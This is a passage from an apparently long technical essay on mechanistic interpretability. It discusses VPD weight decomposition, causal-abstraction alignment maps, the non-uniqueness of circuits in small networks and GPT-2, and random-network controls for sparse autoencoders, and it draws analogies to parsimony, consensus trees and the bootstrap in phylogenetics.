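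VPD rules out the lookup table with its subset test, which requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant components is removed, fully or partly. The component for one input must therefore still work when the components for a thousand other inputs are switched on, and there is no reason to expect this of invented components. The test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should work on both.

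The same test separates the two descriptions of the coloured shapes. Suppose a matrix passes colour and shape on unchanged, and the six directions for colours and shapes are perpendicular and have length 1. The matrix splits into six rank-one pieces, one per direction. When the input is a blue square, the four pieces for other colours and shapes produce nothing, so removing them doesn't change the output. The other description uses nine compound pieces, each of which reads a combination of colour and shape and writes half of it back, multiplied by the input's score on that combination. The "blue square" piece alone gives the right output, because the input scores 2 on its direction. But the input also scores 1 on the "blue circle" direction, so switching that piece on as well gives one and a half times as much blue as there should be and adds half a circle. The six pieces therefore pass the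 test and the nine fail it, whichever code we use, provided that the difference affects later layers.

This is a better argument for the six than any count of bits, because it depends on what the matrix does. But it comes from the subset test rather than from MDL, whose preference for short descriptions applies only among those that pass the test.

### VPD's five losses

VPD trains a separate network to predict each subcomponent's importance at each position in the text, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). During training, it multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, so that it can weaken the unimportant ones by any amount. Two losses measure how much this changes the output, one using random multipliers and the other using multipliers adjusted to make the change as large as possible. Three more losses penalise the total importance, subcomponents that are important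 too often, and the gap between the subcomponents' sum and the real weights.

Random removals can miss large errors. Suppose 10,000 inactive subcomponents each contribute to an output, half adding 0.01 and half subtracting 0.01. Removing each one with 50% probability typically shifts the output by about 0.5. An adversary that removes all the negative ones shifts it by 50. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, adversarial removals from the resulting decompositions could make the output worse than random guessing.

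But the example also shows that an adversary can be too strict. Networks in superposition should have this kind of faint interference, and we would not usually say that all 10,000 subcomponents were at work. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure robustness with an adversary that must use the same multipliers on a whole batch of text, so that it finds systematic flaws instead of accidents of one input. They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which removals a researcher might realistically want to make. That is sensible, but it makes the standard for a correct decomposition depend partly on the researcher's plans.

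### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

At a typical position, 205 subcomponents are active, or 2.1% of the live ones. The table shows the model's prediction error on new text (its cross-entropy loss) with different subcomponents in place. It also shows what share of the original training the model itself had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training |
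|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing everything that VPD labels unimportant raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94. The original model had reached that higher loss about an eighth of the way through training, so the 205 active subcomponents account for what it had learned by then. Much of what it learned later depends on subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant. VPD still does about as well as an SAE with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10% by this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison is rough, since it assumes that both models used their training equally efficiently.

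The adversary's results are worse. They are given as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predictions move from the original model's and is zero when the two agree.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8 from the original predictions. After 160 steps, the adversary has made the model far worse than random guessing by altering only "unimportant" subcomponents. Harmless noise can't easily explain all of this damage, because the adversary had to use the same set of multipliers for 128 passages of text. But it could adjust tens of thousands of multipliers, so some of the damage may be specific to those passages. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that a better decomposition could be substantially more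 robust.

A comparison with transcoders provides stronger evidence for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders, like VPD, to reproduce the model's final output, and replaced all four MLPs at once. Transcoders trained on activations from the original model raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when they received those activations, but by about 3 when they received activations that earlier replacements had altered. They had learned to predict the output in one situation without computing what the MLPs compute. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both situations. Its training includes similar disturbances, which partly prepared it for this test, but a method that is accurate only under its training conditions is a poor guide to mechanisms.

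The complete dictionary of subcomponents is not much shorter than the network, and may be longer. Each live subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so all of them together contain between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million weights in the matrices they describe. The description is shorter for a single position, where one has to examine only about 1% to 3% as many numbers as the full set of weights. VPD identifies the subcomponents active at that position with an importance predictor that, going by its published dimensions, has more than 500 million parameters. MDL doesn't count these parameters, since the description only lists the active subcomponents, but anyone who wants to know in advance which ones a new input will use has to rely on the predictor.

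The figure of 205 also depends on the weight of the importance penalty, one of the most sensitive settings in the method. If the weight is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the output badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents stay active. λ plays the same role in an SAE. VPD's count stayed steady under different maximum capacities, but this doesn't show that it would stay steady under a different penalty weight.

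### No general measure of simplicity

VPD uses rank as its main measure of simplicity, but rank can hide complexity. Suppose one rank-one piece detects "not" and another detects "never", and both write to the same output direction *u*. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the directions they read, their sum is

*uv*₁ᵀ + *uv*₂ᵀ = *u*(*v*₁ + *v*₂)ᵀ

which is again a single rank-one piece. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are perpendicular and the words never occur at the same position, one combined piece and two separate ones both pass the subset test. Both descriptions also have one active piece per occurrence. Rank and the importance penalty therefore can't tell us whether the network has a single negation detector or two word detectors.

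VPD's fourth loss breaks the tie. For each subcomponent, it multiplies *s*, the number of positions at which the subcomponent is important, by log₂(1 + *s*). A subcomponent that is important at 500 positions adds about 4,480 to the loss, while two that are important at 250 positions each add about 3,990 together, so the split lowers the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced this loss because some subcomponents in earlier runs seemed to do two unrelated jobs. They also justify it with an argument from MDL that a frequently used subcomponent has to be stored more precisely, because any error in it does damage more often. But they say they chose the formula largely by trying things out.

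The formula may well separate unrelated jobs that share a direction. But it would also split "not" from "never" in a network that treats them the same, and the penalty would then have produced the boundary between the two "mechanisms", rather than anything the network does with the two words.

Bushnaq and colleagues want short descriptions of the *computation*, including what happens at the nonlinearities, but VPD shortens the description of the weights used in it. They call this a proxy and say that the field lacks a principled, general-purpose measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. For now, "the simplest decomposition" means the simplest by rank and frequency of use.

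### Grouping subcomponents

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, perhaps in different layers, so VPD has an optional last step that groups them. It starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs, using nearly the same cost function as APD, including α. Subcomponents are good candidates for merging if they tend to be important at the same positions. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they seldom used the groups because the subcomponents were usually interpretable without them. They also note that the query and key subcomponents of an induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, may never be important at the same position, so the procedure would have no basis for grouping them.

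*Coactivation*, or being important at the same positions, is only one way to define similarity, and pheneticists would recognise the problem of choosing a definition. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten measures. He had predicted that Fisher cosine, which compares the effects of subcomponents on the output, would do better than coactivation. But on 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms, coactivation scored 0.99 and Fisher cosine scored −0.01, where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance.

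Even the cut-off for calling a subcomponent important changed the score. Coactivation scored 0.98 with a cut-off of 0.1 but only 0.76 with a cut-off of 0.01, VPD's default.

On 27 other decompositions with planted correct groups, Fisher cosine scored 0.36 and coactivation scored about zero. Mayner treats this as a special case because coactivation carried no information there. I think it still shows a limit of coactivation, which works when the parts of a mechanism are needed on the same inputs and different mechanisms are needed on different inputs. If a network isn't built that way, coactivation can fail completely, and in a language model we might not notice.

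Mayner also tested how the groupings affected the 67-million-parameter model's output. Groups based on coactivation preserved the model's predictions better than groups from two gradient-based methods. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", switching on the relevant coactivation groups restored 99.9% of the model's support for "her", while the alternatives restored almost none. However, the alternatives disrupted the model less on unrelated text. Coactivation is the better choice for isolating a behaviour, but this doesn't show that its groups are the model's own.

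### Does training produce sparse mechanisms?

If Sober is right that simplicity is evidence only given assumptions about the process that produced the data, then for a network those assumptions must be about training. A short description that passes the subset test is evidence about how the network works if training tends to build separate mechanisms and use few of them at a time. If training instead tends to spread every computation over all the weights, the description is at best a convenient summary.

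VPD can't establish this by itself, because the method already assumes it. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise there would be no separable parts to find. APD and its successors also assume that mechanisms combine by addition in the weights. Braun and colleagues say that whether this holds for realistic networks is an empirical question, although existing theories of computation in superposition satisfy the assumption.

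Researchers often say that training has a *simplicity bias*, meaning that of the many weight settings that fit the data, it tends to find ones that compute fairly simple functions. Even if this is right, the resulting mechanisms need not be sparse, with few parts active on each input. A network that averages all its inputs computes a very simple function but uses every weight every time. The lookup table is sparse, since it uses one component at a time, but it is about as complicated as a description of the data can be, so a bias towards simple functions would help to rule it out.

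Weight decay, a common training technique that steadily shrinks the weights, is a more specific candidate. It acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a signal must pass through the network with a total strength of 1, either along one route or split equally between two. The table gives the smallest possible penalty in each case when a route's strength is the product of its weights.

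| Weights per route | One route | Two routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 |

Weight decay favours spreading the signal out when each route has a single weight, makes no difference when each has two, and favours concentrating the signal when each has three. A transformer has routes of many lengths, because its residual stream lets signals skip layers, and its nonlinearities complicate the calculation further. Weight decay, which Bushnaq and colleagues used for their own model, therefore gives no general reason to expect either sparse or spread-out mechanisms.

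The best evidence for sparsity in these experiments is that VPD found a sparse decomposition of a real language model. Just 2.1% of the live subcomponents were enough to keep the loss below 3, and many of them responded to recognisable things, such as opening brackets or forms of "to be". If the model had spread every computation evenly over its weights, the penalties should have forced a much worse trade-off between sparsity and loss. To judge how much better this is than chance, we would need to know what VPD finds in a network that has learned nothing.

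The evidence against this is that the remaining subcomponents matter too. They account for most of the last 0.2 of the loss, and an adversary can use them to wreck the model's performance. Some important subcomponents also aren't sparse. In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent direct attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, and they are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. VPD could isolate this pair, but MDL can only separate mechanisms that are sometimes used without each other. If two unrelated mechanisms were both needed on every input, the grouping step would merge them, because listing them separately would require an extra index every time.

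These results fit a model whose computation is partly sparse, where a core of subcomponents accounts for most of the computation on each input and many others contribute weakly. For such a model, a short description is a reasonable guide to the core but not to its boundary.

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, networks may be easy to train because so many different settings of the weights work equally well, a property called *degeneracy*. Degeneracy helps the subset test, since it means that some changes to the weights leave the output alone. But it may also mean that the best decomposition isn't unique. Runs of VPD from different random starting points agree only partly, and Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has a whole space of equally good sets of components, all faithful to its mechanisms.

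## When several decompositions fit equally well

To find out whether a network has many equally good decompositions, researchers would have to list and test every candidate explanation, which is possible only in very small networks. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues did this for networks they had trained on logic gates.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

One of these networks computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues first found 85 perfect circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They then asked which logic gates the neurons in each circuit could be computing, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network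 where each step could happen. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which use no more of the network than they need.

Some of this variety is harmless. Suppose neuron P is high when at least one input is 1, neuron Q is high when both are, and the output is high when P is high and Q is low. If we read "high" as 1 for every neuron, P computes OR, Q computes AND, and the output is "P and not Q". If we read "high" as 0 for P only, P computes NOR of the inputs and the output is NOR of P and Q. The two descriptions differ only in how they label P's states. Each further neuron doubles the number of possible labellings, so a large count of interpretations can look more alarming than it is.

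The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss. If P belongs to one perfect circuit but not to another, the first implies that the network needs P and the second implies that it doesn't.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the researchers trained it on more tasks. A larger network has more spare parts, which a circuit can include or leave out without changing the output, and each extra task probably uses some of those parts. XOR is also an easy test to pass, since it has only four possible inputs. But the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that classified handwritten digits.

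### Interchange interventions

To search a network for an algorithm, we need a standard for when the network implements it. The usual standard is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network. Geiger et al. (2025) describe activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering in these terms.

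*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the test with a simple task. The network receives four objects and has to say whether comparing the first two gives the same result as comparing the last two. One candidate algorithm works out separately whether each pair matches, then checks whether the two answers agree.

Suppose the objects are red, red, blue and green. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the correct output is "no". In another input, the left pair is red and blue, which don't match. If we give the algorithm the left answer from this other input, both of its answers are now "doesn't match", so its output changes to "yes". The researcher makes the same swap in the network by patching in the activations that supposedly hold the left answer for the other input. If the network's output also changes to "yes", the network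 and the algorithm agree on this swap. The swap is called an *interchange intervention*, and the share of swaps on which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA).

To make the swap, the researcher has to know which activations hold the left answer, and these may be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced a method for finding them by gradient descent. The method learns a rotation of the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. The rotation is an *alignment map*, and in principle any reversible function can serve as one.

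*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To locate them, researchers also need to divide the network into blocks and match each variable to its own block.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. The proof needs five assumptions:

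- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can itself perform the algorithm's computation. Since no two inputs share an activation vector, the map can use the vector to calculate the algorithm's intermediate value for that input and write it in one coordinate, while the other coordinates still identify the input. A swap replaces that value with one from another input. If the two values differ, the resulting combination matches no real input, so the map can convert it back into whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer.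 Such a map is much like the lookup table that VPD's subset test rules out.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives every input its own activations, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. But the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

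In their experiments, flexible maps could often be learned. One task was *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model had nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, even before training began. The model only started to learn the task at about step 3,000. Linear maps reached nearly perfect IIA only once the model had finished training.

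Flexible maps can also erase findings about where a network does something. In a small network trained on the matching task, IIA with linear maps fell substantially at the third layer, as if the answers to the two comparisons had become harder to manipulate there. The drop disappeared with nonlinear maps.

However, one algorithm for the matching task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the nonlinear map was too small. Sutter and colleagues also found low IIA when they trained a map on IOI sentences with one set of names and tested it on another. Testing on new names can therefore expose a map that has memorised its examples, though a map could pass this test and still perform some of the computation attributed to the network.

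Another remedy is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this restriction. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps more flexible than rotations can still link unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Yet rotations alone failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility.

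### Queries, explanations and errors

Whether an explanation is unique therefore depends on what the researcher allows as an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scanning study that detected "activity" in a dead fish, makes such choices explicit. It defines an interpretability task by

- the *queries*, or questions about the network that an explanation should answer, and how much each one counts
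- the *admissible explanations*, such as all circuits or all linear alignment maps
- the *error measure*, which scores an explanation's answer against what the network really does.

An explanation is best if it has the lowest average error over the queries. The task is identifiable if only one admissible explanation is best, apart from symmetries the researcher has agreed to ignore. In the XOR experiment, the queries were the network's outputs on four inputs and the admissible explanations were its circuits. Since 85 circuits had no error, the task was not identifiable. For IIA, the queries are the swaps, the admissible explanations are the alignments between the algorithm and the network, and each answer is either right or wrong.

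On this account, identifiability depends on the question as well as the network. One question about a network may have a unique answer, while another has thousands. No choice of task is uniquely correct, but once a researcher has fixed one, it is a matter of fact which explanations do best. Testing more inputs of the same kind can reduce sampling error, but it won't separate explanations that agree on all such inputs.

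### Two pathways that do the same job

An appendix to *Dead Salmons* works through a network so small that we can check every explanation by hand. The input X is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

There are four possible circuits: neither node, A only, B only, or both. To test a circuit, we set the nodes outside it to 0. A alone gives the right output, and so does B alone. If we also ask for the smallest circuit, A and B tie, because swapping them doesn't change the network. A simplicity rule that treats the two nodes alike cannot choose between them, whether it counts nodes or bits.

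A preference that treats A and B alike cannot choose between the two minimal circuits, and simplicity rules favor minimal circuits. The appendix states more generally that no such preference can select a unique explanation. That is too strong, because a preference for *larger* circuits treats A and B alike and selects the circuit containing both.

We can break the tie by intervening on the network. If we set A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit with only B can't represent this change, so it predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. The table gives each circuit's error rate if X is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

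| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the circuit with both nodes is right every time. The smallest circuits that reproduced the behaviour each left out half the mechanism.

Two pathways in a real network would rarely be exactly symmetrical, so a simplicity rule would usually pick one, perhaps because it had one fewer edge. This would hide the problem rather than solve it, because the network would still contain the other pathway.

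### Too little evidence or too many causes

*Dead Salmons* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. One is *underspecification*, in which the evidence and the rules are too loose to exclude wrong explanations. The remedy is to admit fewer explanations, for example by limiting their complexity. The other is *overdetermination*, in which the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. The remedy is to ask more searching questions, as we did by intervening on A and B.

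The wrong remedy can do harm or fail. In the network with two pathways, a stricter preference for small circuits still discards a working pathway. With unlimited alignment maps, more swaps don't help, because the theorem already covers every swap between real inputs. *Dead Salmons* associates underspecification mainly with methods that only observe a network, such as sparse autoencoders, and overdetermination with methods that intervene. Flexible alignment maps don't fit this pattern well, because researchers use them to intervene, but the problem is that they admit too many explanations.

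More searching questions help because, if at least one admissible explanation answers every question correctly, adding a question can eliminate others but never bring one back. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and only a magnet shows the difference. In a large network, though, we may not know which test would show the difference. Some pathways act as backups only in certain contexts, so researchers can't tell in advance which interventions would reveal them.

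### Consensus trees

Systematists often face ties too. Suppose four species, A, B, C and D, have two characters with the pattern 1100 and two with 1010. By the same count as before, AB|CD and AC|BD each need six steps, and AD|BC needs eight. Parsimony rules out AD|BC but leaves the other two tied.

In such cases, systematists usually report a *consensus tree*. A strict consensus keeps only the groups that appear in every tied tree, and a majority-rule consensus keeps those that appear in more than half. In the four-species example, the tied trees have no group in common, so the consensus is a star in which all four branches meet at one point.

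With more species, a consensus often keeps some groups. Suppose we add two species, E and F, that share a trait A to D lack and have state 0 for the other four characters. Six trees now tie at seven steps. All six separate E and F from the rest, so the consensus keeps this group. Three of the trees group A with B and the other three group A with C, so both kinds of consensus leave those relationships unresolved.

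A consensus tree summarises what the tied trees agree on and is not one of the best trees. If we read the four-species star literally, as all the lineages splitting at once, it would need eight steps, more than either tree it summarises.

### What a consensus for networks would contain

Circuit researchers could report ties in the same way, but the usual procedure prevents it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that standard methods average the importance of each connection over all the examples of a task and return one circuit. This assumes the network handles every example the same way, and no step in the procedure could show otherwise.

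Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, come close to a majority-rule consensus. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers grouped tokens by how common they were in the model's training data and ran the extraction three times for each group. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger, as if each model had specialised mechanisms. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

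To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The Pythia result is therefore fairly good evidence that the different circuits did not reflect different computations, at least at the level of connections between attention heads and MLPs. The team did not test for specialisation within a component or at particular positions in the text. They recommend running an extraction several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

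Keeping only what the runs share can miss the whole mechanism when pathways are redundant. In the network with nodes A and B, the two minimal circuits have nothing in common, so their strict consensus is an empty circuit that fails half the time. Describing the mechanism would also require stating that either A or B is enough, just as a systematist can describe the tied trees behind an unresolved branching.

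A tie between circuits also means something different from a tie between evolutionary trees. The species branched in only one order, so at most one of the tied trees is right, and the consensus shows what the systematist doesn't know. In the network with two pathways, both circuits work because both pathways exist, so "A or B is enough" is a fact about the network. A useful report would therefore include the shared parts, the alternatives, and the interventions the researcher used to distinguish ignorance from redundancy. It would also name the queries and the admissible explanations, because changing either can create or remove a tie.

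Whether researchers notice a tie can also depend on the level of detail at which they test circuits. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the search had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the selected connections. It also hid the differences between circuits, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that there was no tie.

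Listing alternatives requires a way to decide when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require stating either explanation. They make variants of two models by altering components outside their circuits, then check whether the two sets of variants can be distinguished using the models' internal representations. If not, they treat the models as sharing an interpretation.

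Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers they had built to check whether a list contained each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another but only 0.01 to the counting algorithms. The measure could therefore distinguish broad strategies as well as individual algorithms. But it starts from a circuit somebody has already found, so it can't be used to choose among circuits that fit equally well.

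### Ties in larger networks

A network that computes XOR may be a poor guide to language models. Méloux and colleagues' own results support this objection, since they found fewer explanations as they added tasks. A language model learns a huge number of tasks, so it might have little spare capacity and therefore few alternative circuits.

However, the number of explanations also grew with the size of the network, and language models are much larger. We can't tell from the tiny networks which effect is stronger in language models, so we have to look for alternative explanations there. Repeated extractions from the Pythia models, which had learned from ordinary text, still gave different circuits for the same task.

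In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for alternative circuits. They searched GPT-2 for a *sheaf*, a circuit that performs the task even with the output of every other connection set to zero. They then searched again, penalizing the reuse of connections from the first sheaf. For IOI, this gave one sheaf with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, each about 4% of the total. Both solved the task every time, yet they shared only 96 connections. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46.

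The team then found 20 good sheaves, and the set of connections shared by all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They also found a sheaf with only three connections, and they could still find another good sheaf after banning any one of the three. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-2 has a small set of connections necessary for IOI.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a shared core, whereas Chen and colleagues found almost separate sheaves. The two studies used different models and tasks, and only Chen and colleagues' search penalised overlap. Connections that recur in runs without this penalty may be the easiest to find, and the model may still work without them. So a majority-rule consensus of circuits can be repeatable even if the model doesn't need it.

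Chen and colleagues conclude that these alternatives are a feature of the model's normal operation. Their experiments don't fully establish this, because setting about 96% of the connections to zero is far from normal operation. There are also so many ways to choose about 1,200 connections from more than 32,000 that the search might assemble a working solution the intact model never uses, much as a flexible alignment map can itself carry out an algorithm. Running the same search on an untrained model would help test this.

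Even if some of the sheaves are products of the search, the objection about toy networks doesn't show that there is only one correct circuit. Every sheaf passed the test that researchers would have used to certify a single one. Anyone who had stopped after the first search would have had a sparse, accurate circuit for IOI and no sign that another circuit, with over 90% of its connections different, would do equally well.

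## Tests on random systems and on systems with known structure

If a search finds 20 good circuits for one task, they may be 20 things GPT-2 does, or the search may be able to assemble circuits from any large network. Two kinds of control experiment help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers can run a method on a system that lacks the structure they are looking for and see what it returns. They can also run it on a system whose structure they know, because they built it or recorded its history, and see whether the method recovers that structure.

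### Shuffled and resampled characters

Systematists needed random controls because a clustering program produces a hierarchy from any table, even one filled with random numbers, and parsimony always produces a shortest tree. Faith and Cranston (1991), in *Could a Cladogram This Short Have Arisen by Chance Alone?*, proposed comparing the length of that tree with the lengths of the shortest trees from shuffled data. For each character separately, a program reassigns the states at random among the species. A character with two 1s and two 0s keeps two of each, but different characters now agree only by chance. The *permutation tail probability* (PTP) is the share of tables whose shortest tree is at least as short as the original table's.

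The three characters used earlier, 1100, 1100 and 1010, have a shortest tree of four steps. After shuffling, each character is equally likely to favour any of the three possible trees. The probability that all three characters favour the same tree, which gives three steps, is 1/9. The probability that exactly two agree, which gives four steps, is 2/3. The PTP is the sum of these probabilities, 7/9, so these data show no sign of structure. Ten characters that all had the pattern 1100 would give a PTP of 1/19,683.

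A low PTP shows that the characters agree more than they would by chance, but not that the tree is right. Suppose 50 characters favour AB|CD and 50 favour AC|BD. The two trees tie at 150 steps, so the data do not favour either. Yet only about one shuffled table in 800 has a tree that short, because shuffling seldom makes 50 or more of the 100 characters favour the same tree. *Long-branch attraction* also produces agreement. In Felsenstein's four-species example with 1,000 characters, a shuffled table would have a tree as short as the wrong one less than one time in a million. *Permutation Tests and Outgroups* (1996) reports that the usual treatment of outgroups also biases the PTP towards finding structure.

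The *bootstrap* instead measures how much the tree would vary if the systematist had collected other characters. Felsenstein (1985), in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*, adapted it from general statistics. A program draws *n* characters at random with replacement from a table of *n*, so some appear several times and others drop out. It infers a tree from this new table and repeats the process many times. A group's bootstrap support is the share of these trees that contain it, and Felsenstein treated 95% as significant.

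If three characters support a group and none conflicts with it, the group is lost only when a sample leaves out all three, which happens with probability (1 − 3/*n*)^*n*. This is always under 5%, so three uncontradicted characters are enough for 95% support, provided they evolved independently. Felsenstein thought lack of independence was the most serious practical difficulty. If 50 correlated characters carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, the trees will vary too little and the systematist will be overconfident.

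Felsenstein also warned that the bootstrap does not correct an inconsistent method. It estimates how closely the result matches the tree that the same method would infer from many more characters, and that tree may be wrong. With the 1,000 characters above, almost every bootstrap sample would give the wrong tree. Retraining an SAE on fresh samples of text has the same limit, because if the sparsity penalty rewards absorption, absorption will recur each time.

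The cladists Grant and Kluge rejected the bootstrap more thoroughly. In *Data exploration in phylogenetic inference* (2003), they argued that it measures reliability only if the characters represent all characters, as a random sample would, and that systematists' characters never do. They would use "support" only for how decisively the evidence refutes rival trees. Their sampling argument is a good reason not to read a bootstrap value of 95% as the probability that a group is real. But a group that disappears when a few characters are removed is still a fragile result, however the systematist chose the characters.

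### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

For a neural network, the obvious equivalent of a shuffled table is a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

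- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance, matrix by matrix, as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the input
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurred.

To score an SAE, they sampled 100 latents. A language model wrote a description of each latent from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated it. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noisy embeddings stayed near 0.5. The random versions did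 relatively worse in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues, however, had found that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

The examples suggest that the latents were not artifacts of the SAEs. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent fired on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". Random layers do not erase which word came in. If the input is a sparse sum of features, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, a sparse sum of the same features along new directions. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and their toy experiments suggest that random networks may also make their inputs sparser. The "papers" latent therefore corresponds to something in the network, but training did not put it there. It scores well because "fires on the word *papers*" is an easy description to check.

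Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, which is closer to what people hope an SAE will find. A high average score cannot show that an SAE has found such latents.

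Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and instead restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well or better when used to edit facts.

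However, a soft-frozen SAE is a poor substitute for a random one. A unit-length direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6 at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a learned part that size leaves plenty of room to learn. The SAEs with truly frozen decoders did worse, explaining 58% of the variance where a trained SAE explained 85%, and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts where trained ones scored 0.72 to 0.74.

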